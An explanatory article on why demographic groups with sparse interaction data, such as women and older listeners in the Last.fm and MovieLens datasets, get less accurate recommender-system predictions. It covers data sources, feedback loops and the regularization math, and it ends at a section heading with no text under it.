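# Sparse data and unequal prediction error across demographic groups in recommender systems

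## What does it mean for a group to have sparse data?

A recommender system is software that picks from a large catalogue the few items a person is most likely to want, such as songs, films, products or job vacancies. Most of these systems learn from records of what people rate, play, buy and click. Some demographic groups leave fewer of these records than others, and since at least the mid-2010s researchers have asked whether those groups get worse predictions as a result.

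In statistical theory, a model fitted to fewer observations tends to make larger errors, so we might expect a recommender system to predict less accurately for groups with less data. Studies of real datasets have found mixed results, which depend partly on how the researchers score the predictions. "Less data" is also imprecise, because a group can be short of data in at least three ways, and density, the usual summary figure, measures only one of them.

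### The interaction matrix

Researchers usually lay the records out as an interaction matrix: a table with one row per user and one column per item, in which a cell holds a value only where the service recorded an interaction. A small invented example, with ratings from one to five stars:

| User | Age | Thriller 1 | Thriller 2 | Musical 1 | Musical 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | over 50 | | | 5 | |
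| Ben | over 50 | | | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | under 50 | 4 | 5 | 2 | |
| Dev | under 50 | 5 | 4 | | 1 |
| Eva | under 50 | 3 | | 4 | |

Eleven of the 20 cells hold a rating. Density is the share of filled cells, here 55%, and sparsity is the share of empty ones, here 45%, so higher sparsity means less data. Some texts mistakenly use "sparsity" for the share of filled cells, so it helps to check which meaning a text uses.

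Real matrices are much emptier. MovieLens 1M, a widely used public set of film ratings, has about a million ratings from 6,040 users on 3,952 films. In *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025) put its density at 4.19%, which is high by the standards of the field.

Star ratings are explicit feedback, in which the user states an opinion. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as purchases, browsing or plays, from which a system infers an opinion. It is more plentiful but harder to interpret. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) built a television recommender and found that missing views were especially hard to interpret. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been out when it aired. Recorded views are also ambiguous, because a viewer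 might watch a favourite film once and a mediocre series every week.

One way to handle viewing data is to split each record into a preference and a confidence weight. The preference is 1 if the person has watched the show and 0 if not, and the weight is 1 + 40 × (number of viewings). A show watched twice gets a weight of 81 and an unwatched show a weight of 1, so empty cells stay in the calculation as weak evidence of disinterest. This is why Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe implicit feedback as "densely filled". But the added zeros don't record anyone's behaviour, and the density relevant to group comparisons counts only recorded interactions. The 0/1 matrix remains a standard starting point, for instance in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025).

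### Filling in the empty cells

Collaborative filtering predicts one user's preferences from the recorded behaviour of many users. Eva has not rated Thriller 2, but Carla and Dev have, and both liked it. Each of their ratings should count more if that person's tastes have closely matched Eva's, which the system can judge only from other items that both that person and Eva have rated.

Matrix factorization is the form of collaborative filtering that turns up most often in work on group differences. It gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, a vector, and predicts a rating from the two. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, a paper on fairness in collaborative filtering, write it as:

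predicted rating = user vector · item vector + user offset + item offset

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The offsets account for harsh raters and for films that nearly everyone likes. Koren and colleagues also keep the overall average as a separate term. In their hypothetical example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* runs 0.5 above average, and Joe rates 0.3 below it, so the first estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. The vectors then adjust for Joe's taste. With invented vectors of (0.5, −1.0) for Joe and (0.8, 0.6) for the film, the product is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which lowers the prediction to 3.7 stars.

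Training searches for the vectors and offsets that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual ratings over the filled cells. This sum has one term per filled cell, so Ana contributes one term and Carla contributes three. Training also adds a penalty on large vector entries so that the model does not simply memorise the few ratings it has.

Rampisela (2026) notes in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that newer recommenders use deep neural networks, and some use large language models. The same measures of error and accuracy also apply to them.

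### Scoring the predictions

Researchers mostly test recommenders offline. They hide part of the recorded data, train on the rest, and compare the output with what they hid.

Prediction error is the natural score for ratings. Squared error is the square of the difference between the predicted and true ratings. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it is measured in stars, like the ratings. If one prediction misses by half a star and another by two stars, the average miss is 1.25 stars but the RMSE is about 1.46, because squaring gives extra weight to the larger miss.

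Many services care more about the list they show than the predicted number, so researchers evaluate lists with ranking metrics. For example, a list of five films might include two of the three hidden films a user liked, in first and fourth place. Precision is the share of the list that is relevant, here 2/5. Recall is the share of the relevant films that made the list, here 2/3. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also accounts for position. Each relevant film at rank *i* adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, and the total is divided by the highest possible total. Here that gives 1.43/2.13, or 0.67. If the same two films were in fourth and fifth place, NDCG would fall to 0.38, while precision and recall would not change.

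The group gap is the difference between two groups' averages on any of these scores. All the ranking metrics share a weakness, which is that evaluators usually count an item with no recorded interaction as irrelevant. Rampisela points out that this understates how good a recommender is, since users may well like items they have never rated or clicked. Sparse data therefore affects evaluation as well as training.

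### Few members, small profiles, missing kinds of item

In the film table, the over-50s have filled three of their eight cells and the under-50s eight of their twelve. That comparison combines several differences between the groups. Only two of the five users are over 50. They have rated 1.5 films each on average, compared with 2.7 for the under-50s, and neither has rated a thriller.

A group can have sparse data because it has few members. Yao and Huang call this population imbalance, which they define as different types of user occurring with different frequencies. A type can be a subgroup of a demographic group. In their simulated course recommender, half of the users are women and half are men, but women who enjoy science and engineering courses are 10% of all users, while women who do not are 40%. For men, the figures are 40% and 10%. A system given only each student's gender therefore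 has data from many women but from few who enjoy science and engineering, whose tastes it is most likely to get wrong.

A group with fewer users can have larger profiles, meaning more interactions recorded per user. In *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*, Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021) assembled a large dataset of listening logs from the music site Last.fm. It has 8,892 users aged 30 and over and 37,228 younger ones. The older users average more different tracks (8,105 against 6,666), but the younger users average more total plays (29,448 against 27,628), so a claim that one group has smaller profiles should specify whether it counts tracks or plays.

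Observation bias means that some kinds of user are less likely than others to have interactions recorded with certain kinds of item. It can exist even when every group has the same amount of data. In one of Yao and Huang's simulated settings, a woman with no taste for science has a 60% chance of having rated any given course that appeals mostly to women, 20% for a science course and 10% for a course that appeals mostly to men. For a man with no taste for science, the corresponding chances are 5%, 50% and 35%. The percentages add up to 90 for both of these groups and for the two groups of science enthusiasts. If the three kinds of course are equally numerous, every group has therefore rated 30% of the catalogue on average, and the groups differ only in which courses they tend to have rated.

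A group's density is its average profile size divided by the number of items, so it does not depend on how many members the group has or which items they used. A group's share of all filled cells does depend on its number of members, multiplied by their average profile size, but neither measure reflects observation bias.

### Women and men on Last.fm

Melchiorre and colleagues sampled 19,972 users and 99,831 tracks from the Last.fm data for their experiments and found that accuracy differed between women and men. The pairs, densities and shares below are calculated from the counts they published by gender.

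| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 4,415 | 15,557 | 22.1% |
| Different tracks per user, average | 101 | 153 | |
| User–track pairs (filled cells) | about 446,000 | about 2,380,000 | 15.8% |
| Plays | 3,397,310 | 16,508,962 | 17.1% |
| Density of the group's rows | 0.10% | 0.15% | |
| Tracks with at least one listener | 70,980 | 99,810 | |

Women have less data than men in this dataset for two reasons. They make up less than a quarter of the users, and each has on average about a third fewer recorded tracks than a man, whether because women listened to fewer tracks or because they logged fewer of them. As a result, women account for less than 16% of the user-track pairs with at least one play. Their share of total plays is a little higher, but Melchiorre and colleagues converted each pair's play count to 0 or 1 before training. This removed repeat plays, so the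 share of pairs better measures the data the models had to learn from.

Women's data is 99.90% sparse and men's is 99.85%. The difference is easier to see as density, which is 0.10% for women and 0.15% for men. These figures are hard to compare with those from other datasets, since MovieLens 1M is about 30 times denser than this sample as a whole. Profile length also varies widely within each group. The standard deviations, 121 tracks for women and 182 for men, are larger than the averages, so many women have longer profiles than the typical man.

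It is harder to tell whether the sample also has observation bias. In it, 28,851 tracks have no female listener and only 21 have no male listener. This gap need not reflect a difference in taste or exposure, because a smaller group with shorter profiles would reach fewer tracks even if its members chose exactly as the men did. An average track has between four and five female listeners and about 24 male ones, and since listening concentrates on popular music, many obscure tracks would have no female listener by chance. A fair test would draw 4,415 men at random, trim their profiles to the lengths of the women's, and count the tracks that remain. The published totals are not enough for this test, and the data are no longer available for download because of licence issues, according to Johannes Kepler University Linz's *LFM-2b Dataset* page.

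Preparing the sample also reduced the share of women, who had been 28% of the users with a stated gender. Melchiorre and colleagues kept only the last five years of listening, dropped any track a user had played just once, required at least five tracks per user and five listeners per track, and then drew 100,000 tracks at random. About 39% of the men and 28% of the women remained after these steps. Such filters are routine, and they can leave a group with less data than the service holds on it.

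### Which groups the data can show

The groups discussed so far are groups of users, which are sets of rows. The people who make the items also form groups, such as female artists or writers from one country, and their data is in the columns for their songs or books. As with users, a group of makers may be small, its items may have few recorded interactions each, or the interactions may come from only some kinds of listener or reader. Rampisela describes fairness for users as mostly a matter of how well the recommendations suit them, and fairness for providers, here the makers, as mostly a matter of exposure, meaning how often and how high up the system lists their items.

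Research has focused more on users than on item providers. Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Much Ado About Gender*, reviewed papers on search and recommendation from 2017 to 2021 and found 73 with a gender variable. The variable described users in 52 of them and item providers in five. Sixty-two of the 73 treated gender as binary, and none affirmed non-binary identities. Most of the papers used people's own statements of their gender, but some relied on annotators or guessed gender from names, voices and pictures.

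The labels have not become much richer since. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) looked for datasets with at least three user attributes. MovieLens had binary gender, age and occupation, and Last.fm had binary gender, age and country. Most public datasets with any demographic information record only binary gender, age band and country, and many users leave even those blank. Of the 120,322 people in the full Last.fm dataset, 46% have a recorded gender, so researchers cannot include the rest when they compute a gap between genders.

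Combining users' recorded attributes quickly produces small groups. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues split users by all their recorded attributes at once and got between 12 and 36 non-empty groups per dataset. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026), a theoretical paper, allows for up to 2^G intersections of G basic groups, which is 1,024 for ten. Users in each intersection arrive on the platform at their own rate, and a dataset with thousands of women and thousands of users over 50 may still include very few women over 50 from any one country.

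## Why do some groups leave fewer recorded interactions?

The Last.fm sample had fewer women than men, and the women had shorter profiles on average. To build a long profile, a person has to join a service, use it often, find things they like, let the service record what they do, and stay. Demographic groups can differ at any of these steps. Researchers have measured who joins and how much they use a service. They have much less direct evidence on the other steps, and most of what they know about people leaving comes from simulations.

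### Who joins

Some people are not online at all. Worldwide, 77% of men and 71% of women use the internet, according to *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) by the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU. The ratio of women's rate to men's, 0.92, is the same as in 2019. ITU reports wider gaps between high-income and low-income countries (94% and 23%), between urban and rural areas (85% and 58%), and between people aged 15 to 24 and everyone else (82% and 72%).

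Internet access probably explains little of the gender imbalance in the standard datasets. At the rates of internet use that ITU reports, women would be 48% of internet users in a population with as many women as men. Women are 28% of the users in MovieLens 1M, whose members joined in 2000, and 24% in Last.fm 360K, a music dataset in which another 9% of users state no gender. Both datasets are much older than the ITU figures, so the comparison is rough. Still, most of a difference this large probably comes from who chose to use these services.

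A group with few members on one service may have many on another. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 US adults. According to the trade magazine JCK, 78% of the women and 63% of the men in that survey used Facebook, and 42% of the women and 30% of the men used TikTok. Men were more likely to use Reddit (29% against 23%) and X (25% against 16%). Use also varied with education. TikTok was used by 40% of people with at most a high school education and 29% of college graduates, while Reddit was more popular among the graduates.

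### How much they use it

In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) sorted the listeners in Last.fm 360K by total plays into seven bands with roughly equal numbers of people. A group with typical listening habits would therefore have about 14% of its members in each band.

| Group | In the lowest usage band | In the highest usage band |
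|---|---|---|
| 18 and under | 11% | 17% |
| 19–20 | 8% | 18% |
| 21–22 | 9% | 18% |
| 23–24 | 11% | 16% |
| 25–27 | 12% | 15% |
| 28–33 | 15% | 12% |
| 34 and over | 24% | 9% |
| Age not stated | 21% | 10% |
| Men | 13% | 16% |
| Women | 16% | 11% |
| Gender not stated | 20% | 11% |

The number of recorded interactions varies more with age than with gender. Listeners aged 34 and over are more than twice as likely as those aged 18 and under to be in the lowest usage band, and about half as likely to be in the highest. Women are only slightly more likely than men to be light users, and the gender gap is wider among the heaviest users.

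These figures count plays. The dataset lists only each person's top artists, 50 on average and never more than 166, so someone with ten times as many plays does not have ten times as many filled cells in the user-artist matrix. Total plays also build up over the life of an account. If older listeners had joined later on average, they would have lower totals even if they listened just as much each week.

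There is a similar gender gap in film ratings, where each rating fills one cell of the user-item matrix. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, give counts for MovieLens 1M that work out at 174 ratings per man and 144 per woman, so women, who are 28% of the users, contribute 25% of the ratings.

Some people may use a service less because they have less time or interest, and others because it serves them badly. Interaction counts don't show which reason applies. Neophytou and colleagues found that recommendations were generally more accurate for heavier users, and they note that heavier use could lead to better recommendations or the reverse. A single snapshot of the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

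### What the catalogue offers and what the service shows

A listener who can't find her favourite artists will probably play less music. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the logs record only what people played, not what they looked for and failed to find.

The nearest evidence concerns how mainstream listeners' tastes are. Neophytou and colleagues gave each listener a "pop-index", the largest number *p* such that *p*% of the listener's artists are also played by *p*% of other users. A high value means that a person mostly plays artists who are popular with other users. Of the listeners aged 34 and over, 29% fall in the five lowest of 13 pop-index bands, compared with 12% of those aged 18 and under. Older listeners therefore have less typical tastes for this service, and they also use it less, which is consistent with the idea that it suits them less well. Women also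 listen less, but unusual taste is unlikely to explain this, because only 14% of them are in the five lowest bands, compared with 20% of men. However, the index only measures popularity among Last.fm users, and an artist who is unpopular there can still be in the catalogue.

People also can't rate or play things they never come across. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this exposure bias. It can become observation bias if a service shows different items to different groups. In Yao and Huang's course example, women who are rarely recommended science courses seldom rate any, so the system has little data on which women would enjoy one. Teachers or parents, as well as software, may have steered them away from science courses in the first place.

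A service can shape its own records. On MovieLens, for example, a new member's first ratings partly reflect which films the site asked about. Joseph Konstan, one of the site's founders, told Beel and Brunel (2019), in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, that the first films people rated depended on the algorithm that selected films for new members. For most of the site's history, this algorithm chose films by a mix of popularity and entropy, a measure of how varied a film's ratings are.

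Konstan's account has no breakdown by group, and evidence of unequal exposure comes mainly from other settings. Neophytou and colleagues, for instance, cite earlier studies suggesting that women may see fewer recommendations for high-paying jobs. Measuring how unequal exposure affects profile size would require a log of everything the service showed each person, but the standard public datasets contain only ratings or plays.

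### What people disclose

Rating a film is an extra step after watching it, and some people never do it. Those who do may prefer to rate films they liked, or films they hated. De Pasquale and colleagues call this selection bias. Groups might differ in how often they rate films, so two groups could watch the same number of films but leave profiles of different sizes. MovieLens 1M doesn't record which films people watched without rating, so it can't be used to test this.

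Comparisons between groups leave out people who don't state their age or gender, although the service can still train on their plays. In Last.fm 360K, 20% of users give no age, and about a fifth of the people with a missing label are in the lowest usage band. A study that excludes them therefore loses light users disproportionately, and the remaining users have more data on average than the service's full membership.

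### What researchers filter out

Before testing a recommender, researchers often remove users with very short profiles. MovieLens 1M already excludes people who rated fewer than 20 films. The practical reason is that a test needs enough ratings from each person. Konstan's second reason was that people with fewer than 20 ratings might not have got past the start-up stage.

In a sample of an unfiltered MovieLens release, Beel and Brunel found that the rule would remove the 42% of users who had fewer than 20 ratings, but only 5% of all ratings. These users' ratings were also harder to predict, with an average RMSE across six collaborative filtering algorithms of 1.03 stars, compared with 0.84 for everyone else.

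Filters can remove far more users than this. Winter (2025), in *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, applied different minimum interaction counts to five public datasets. A minimum of 20 interactions left about 2% of users in a dataset of Yelp business reviews, 7% in each of two Amazon datasets, and 35% in Gowalla, a record of places people visited. A minimum of five left 14% of the Yelp users. Winter had first cut each dataset to a random three million interactions, which leaves fewer interactions per user, so the same minimums would remove fewer people from the original datasets.

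None of these figures are broken down by demographic group, but the usage table roughly shows which groups a filter would affect most. Neophytou and colleagues dropped everyone with 40 or fewer artists, about 10% of users. If a filter instead removed the whole lowest usage band, it would remove 24% of listeners aged 34 and over, and their share of users with a known age would fall from about 14% to 12.5%. Women's share of users with a known gender would fall by less than one percentage point. The stricter filters and sampling that Melchiorre and colleagues used reduced women's share by more.

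Such a filter also makes the remaining profiles look more similar in length, since it removes the shortest ones from every group. The gap of 174 to 144 ratings in MovieLens 1M covers only people who had rated at least 20 films, and the gap among everyone who signed up could be larger or smaller.

### Who leaves, and how the loop works

Recommender systems keep learning from new records, so a gap in the data can feed on itself:

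1. A group starts with less data than the others.
2. The model learns that group's tastes less well and recommends less suitable items to its members.
3. Those members click, play or buy less, and some of them leave.
4. The service records fewer interactions from the group.
5. The next version of the model trains on these thinner records, and its recommendations suit the group even less.

Users who get poor recommendations may leave, which reduces the data on their group and makes its recommendations worse. Neophytou and colleagues call this a "vicious cycle", but they could not observe it because their datasets don't record departures. Testing for it would require following the same people for months and comparing the quality of their recommendations with what they did next. Performance scores can also be misleading if unhappy users change their habits without leaving. Neophytou and colleagues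 cite research on search engines which found that dissatisfied people may keep using an engine only for very easy queries. Those searches succeed, so the engine appears to serve these people well. Similarly, the heaviest users of a recommender may be the people for whom it happened to work.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, wrote the cycle as an equation for the size of each group:

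members next round = members now × share who stay + newcomers

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's prediction error rises. In a simple example, a model has to predict one number for everybody, and the true value is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. When the groups are equally large, the best prediction is 0 and both groups have a squared error of 1. If chance makes the first group 55% of the users, the best prediction moves to 0.1, which lowers the first group's error to 0.81 and raises the second's to 1.21. If the share who stay is *e* to the power of minus the error, 44% of the first group stay but only 30% of the second. The first group's majority then grows, which moves the prediction further towards that group's true value, and the imbalance keeps increasing.

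Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier, a model that sorts cases into two classes, and let people leave in proportion to the errors they received. Each of two groups started with 1,000 people and gained 1,000 newcomers every round. The classifier was about equally accurate for both groups at first, but small random differences led it to favour one, and after 500 rounds almost everyone in the data belonged to that group. The other group didn't disappear, because newcomers kept arriving. If the classifier was wrong half the time for a group, that group would settle at about 2,000 people, while a group that received no errors would grow to about half a million over the 500 rounds.

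Both examples depend on the model being unable to serve one group better without serving the other worse. A recommender makes a different prediction for each user, so it can more easily serve both groups well, and the effect should be weaker.

Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a study with people, though it tested text autocomplete instead of recommendation. They trained autocomplete systems on mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with the share of African-American English ranging from 10% to 90%. Crowd workers retyped ten tweets of one kind using one of the systems, then said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the 1,000 responses in their equation to simulate retention over time. With ordinary training, simulated retention for African-American English was about 70%, and a different training method raised it to 85%. The evidence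 linking quality to retention is therefore what people said they would do after a short task, and nobody left a service. The workers also retyped whichever tweets they received, regardless of their own dialect.

### Departures and recruitment

A group can shrink on a platform even without a prediction model that learns, if new users resemble existing ones. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) introduced a small simulation in which one of two nearly equal groups fell to 8.9% of the platform's users. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) repeats that result, and De Pasquale and colleagues presented a version of it in May 2026.

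In the 2026 version, a platform has 495 users from Group 1 and 505 from Group 2. Group 2 is slightly more interested in the content, so its members have a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation in each round, compared with 40% for Group 1. Anyone who receives none leaves, and a new user takes their place. The new user's chance of belonging to a group equals that group's current share of the platform. In the first round, on average, Group 1 loses about 297 members and gains about 272, so it ends with 470. It keeps shrinking until it is a small minority.

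The imbalance comes mostly from the rule for newcomers. If the two groups supplied equal numbers of newcomers, the same departure rates would still leave Group 1 with about 45% of the users. The strength of this loop in practice therefore depends on how closely new members resemble existing ones, as they may when people invite their friends. De Pasquale and colleagues assume this resemblance and don't measure it.

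### When nobody leaves

A feedback loop can also change what a group's profiles contain. Mansoury and colleagues simulated this using the real ratings in MovieLens 1M and three recommenders: a factorization model, a method based on similar users, and a list of the most popular films. In each of 20 rounds, they trained the recommender and gave every user a list. Each simulated user picked a film from the list, and the probability of picking a film fell with each position. The researchers then added the film to the user's profile with an invented but plausible rating, and used the updated profiles to train the recommender in the next round.

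Under all three methods, the recommended films became more popular on average from round to round, and women's and men's profiles grew more alike. Mansoury and colleagues compared the genre mix in the profiles with the mix at the start. Women's profiles moved towards the original average of all users, which men had dominated because they supplied 75% of the ratings. Women's profiles also drifted further from their own starting points than men's did. In effect, popularity bias had added films rated mostly by men to women's profiles.

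Some of this drift comes from the simulation's design. Simulated users choose films by position in the list, whether or not the films suit them, so they can't reject poor recommendations. Women also start with shorter profiles, and adding the same number of films changes a short profile more than a long one. Real users would probably reject some of the films, so their profiles would drift less but also grow more slowly.

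Newer simulations confirm the general pattern but provide little evidence about demographic groups. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach ran eight algorithms for 50 rounds on four datasets and found that popularity bias grew more than the added ratings alone would explain. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the variety of what each person consumed fell over time with every recommender and dataset tested. Holzleitner and colleagues left demographic comparisons to future work. Their simulation also can't reproduce a group that falls behind because it uses the service less, since every user adds exactly one rating per round, which makes the profiles more equal in relative size.

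Holzleitner and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation by Akpinar and colleagues that does compare groups. In social networks that recommend people to connect with, the male majority's advantage kept growing. Measures to make the recommendations fairer helped, but the minority remained worse off in the long run.

Few researchers have tested whether remedies for bias still work once a feedback loop is running. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy over several rounds of retraining or on live users. Only six of those reported both fairness and performance.

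## How does having less data make predictions worse?

A feedback loop like the one described above can run only if a model learns a group's tastes less well when it has fewer of the group's records. Theory gives two main reasons to expect this. First, a model estimates a person's tastes less precisely from a short profile, even if many other people share those tastes. Second, a model that can store only a few patterns of taste may leave out one that few people share, even if those people have long profiles. Both arguments rest on simplifying assumptions, and they show how a gap in prediction error between groups could arise, but not how large it is on any real service.

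### Estimating one person's tastes

Matrix factorization learns the user vectors and the item vectors together, which makes its errors hard to analyse. The problem is simpler if the item vectors are already known and only one user's vector has to be found, as when someone joins an established service. Finding that vector is then an ordinary regression in which each rating is an observation, the entries of the item's vector are the explanatory variables, and the entries of the user's vector are the coefficients.

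Benhamouda and Joye (2018), in *How to Profile Privacy-Conscious Users in Recommender Systems*, use this regression in a method that lets people compute their own vectors without revealing their ratings. The vector that minimises squared error over the user's ratings is:

estimated user vector = (Σ *v vᵀ*)⁻¹ (Σ *r v*)

Here *r* is a rating, *v* is the vector of the rated item, and the sums run over the *n* items the user has rated. With a single factor, the formula is a division. Suppose films differ only in how much action they contain, and three films have action scores of 1, −1 and 2. A user rates the first film 0.9 stars above what the offsets predict, the second 0.1 below and the third 0.7 above. The estimated taste for action is (0.9 + 0.1 + 1.4) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.4.

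That estimate is imprecise because ratings are noisy. The same person may give a film four stars one day and three the next, or may like it for reasons that the factors don't capture. Suppose each rating equals the true user vector times the item vector plus independent noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The expected error then follows in four steps:

1. Substituting this expression for *r* in the formula shows that the estimated vector equals the true vector plus an error of (Σ *v vᵀ*)⁻¹ (Σ noise × *v*).
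2. Suppose the *d* factors are uncorrelated across the items the user has rated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then Σ *v vᵀ* is close to *n* times the identity matrix, and the error in each entry of the user's vector has a variance of about σ²/*n*.
3. To predict the rating of a new item, the model multiplies each entry by a factor with a variance of 1 and adds the results. The *d* errors together contribute about *d*σ²/*n*.
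4. The new rating has noise of its own, with a variance of σ², which no model can predict.

expected squared error ≈ σ² + *d*σ²/*n*

With 10 factors and a noise variance of 0.8, the expected squared error is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 for a user with 40 ratings and 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 for a user with 80. The corresponding RMSEs are 1.00 and 0.95 stars. Doubling the number of ratings halves the estimation error, but most of the total error is noise, which stays the same.

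The approximation works only if the user has many more ratings than there are factors. If the factors follow a normal distribution, the exact estimation term is *d*σ²/(*n* − *d* − 1), which is 0.28 for 40 ratings and 0.12 for 80. With 15 ratings it is 2.0, more than twice the noise. With fewer ratings than factors, infinitely many vectors fit the ratings perfectly, so Benhamouda and Joye require at least as many ratings as factors.

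A group's average error depends on the average of 1/*n* across its members, so very short profiles raise it most. For example, everyone in one group might have 60 ratings, while half the members of another have 20 and half have 100. Both groups average 60 ratings and have the same density, but by the simple formula, estimation adds 0.13 to squared error in the first group and 0.24 in the second.

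Among people with long profiles, a moderate difference in profile size has little effect on prediction error. If every man in MovieLens 1M had the men's average of 174 ratings and every woman the women's average of 144, the formula would give an RMSE of about 0.920 stars for men and 0.925 for women.

The same regression shows why observation bias matters. Suppose a student has rated 40 courses, but one of the ten factors, how scientific a course is, has a variance of only 0.1 among them instead of 1. The squared error in her estimated taste for science is then ten times as large. Her expected squared error on a typical course rises from 1.0 to 1.18, the same as for someone with only 21 well-spread ratings. The model may predict well for the kinds of course she usually takes and badly for science courses.

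Sharma and Karypis (2019), in *Adaptive Matrix Completion for the Users and the Items in Tail*, describe an extreme case from earlier research. If a child has never rated a horror film, the data may contain nothing to keep the child's vector away from the vectors of horror films, so the system may recommend those films.

### Too many factors for a short profile

The estimation term also grows with *d*, the number of factors. Extra factors let a model describe tastes in more detail, but each one adds another number to estimate from the same ratings. A larger model can therefore make predictions more accurate for people with long profiles and less accurate for people with short ones.

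Suppose 20 factors capture everything systematic about people's tastes, and the remaining noise has a variance of 0.8. A model that uses only 10 of these factors leaves out some real variation in taste, which acts as extra noise with a variance of 0.12.

| Expected squared error | 10 factors | 20 factors |
|---|---|---|
| User with 40 ratings | 1.150 | 1.200 |
| User with 80 ratings | 1.035 | 1.000 |
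| Average over users, half of each kind | 1.093 | 1.100 |
| Average over ratings | 1.073 | 1.067 |

The larger model, with 20 factors, predicts better than the 10-factor model for heavier users but worse for lighter ones. The 10-factor model has the lower average error if every user counts equally. An ordinary RMSE instead counts every rating equally, which favours the 20-factor model because heavier users supply two thirds of the ratings. A service that tunes its model to minimise RMSE may therefore choose one that is too large for its lighter users.

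Sharma and Karypis found larger errors for items with few ratings in tests on artificial data. They built rating matrices with the same numbers of users and items as two real film datasets, Flixster and a version of MovieLens. They knew every true rating in these matrices, but gave the model only the ratings in cells that people had filled in the real datasets. In the matrices based on Flixster, the model made far fewer accurate predictions for items with 20 ratings or fewer than for items with at least 30.

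The researchers then tested real ratings from a version of the MovieLens dataset with about 21 million ratings from 229,000 users. Errors were larger for the users with the fewest ratings than for those with the most, and they grew as the researchers added factors. The same was true of items with few ratings, while errors for frequently rated items fell. Three other datasets showed similar trends. The researchers did not compare demographic groups, so the results support the link between profile size and error but don't show how much of any group gap it explains.

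The item results also show a limitation of the regression argument, which treats the item vectors as known, although a service has to learn them from ratings too. If a small group likes items that few others rate, predictions for its members combine a poorly estimated user vector with poorly estimated item vectors, even if they have rated many items.

### The pull towards the average

The usual way to reduce these errors is regularization, which penalizes large vector entries during training. In the regression, it adds a constant λ to each diagonal entry of the matrix Σ *v vᵀ*. Under the same assumptions about the factors, this multiplies the estimated vector by *n*/(*n* + λ). The penalty is the same for every user, but the squared error has one term for each rating, so the penalty has less effect on users with many ratings than on users with few.

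With λ = 20, the model keeps 40/60, or 0.67, of the estimated taste of a user with 40 ratings, and 80/100, or 0.80, for a user with 80. This amount of regularization is realistic, since *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), a discussion of methods from Netflix's film-rating contest, gives 10 and 25 as typical constants for a simpler rating model.

The multiplier also has a Bayesian interpretation. Severinski and Salakhutdinov (2014), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, start with a belief about what user vectors usually look like and update it with each user's ratings. Each user's estimated vector falls between the typical vector and the one that best fits their ratings, and it stays close to the typical vector when the user has few ratings. In this interpretation, the best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of tastes between users.

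Salakhutdinov and Mnih (2007), in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, measured how having few ratings per user affects accuracy. They used a difficult sample of Netflix data in which more than half of the 50,000 users had fewer than 10 ratings. For users with fewer than five ratings, their basic model was virtually no more accurate than predicting each film's average rating for everyone.

A film's average rating is closer to the majority's view, like the single prediction in Hashimoto and colleagues' example. Suppose the majority would give a film four stars and a minority would give it two, and 80% of its ratings come from the majority. A user with no profile gets this average, 3.6 stars, as a prediction. That is 0.4 stars too low for the majority and 1.6 stars too high for the minority, so the minority's squared error is 16 times as large.

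A longer profile only partly corrects the prediction. Leaving noise aside, the model should lower its prediction by 1.6 stars for a member of the minority. With 40 ratings, it lowers the prediction by 1.07 stars, to 2.53. With 80 ratings, it lowers it by 1.28 stars, to 2.32, which is still 0.32 stars too high. A member of the majority with 80 ratings gets a prediction of 3.92, which is 0.08 stars too low.

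Regularization still reduces error for most people, because it suppresses noise as well as taste. The next table continues the example with 10 factors, a noise variance of 0.8 and λ = 20. This λ is the best choice if the squared entries of a typical user's true vector add up to 0.4. The last row is for someone whose tastes are twice as far from the average as the typical user's, so the squares add up to 1.6.

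| Expected squared error | 40 ratings | 80 ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Regularization, typical tastes | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Regularization, unusual tastes | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

For people with typical tastes, regularization lowers prediction error and roughly halves the extra error caused by a short profile. For people with unusual tastes, it increases both, and the user with 40 ratings would have received more accurate predictions without it. Regularization could therefore widen the accuracy gap for a group with short profiles and tastes far from the average, even though it makes the system more accurate overall.

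### How a model can miss a small group altogether

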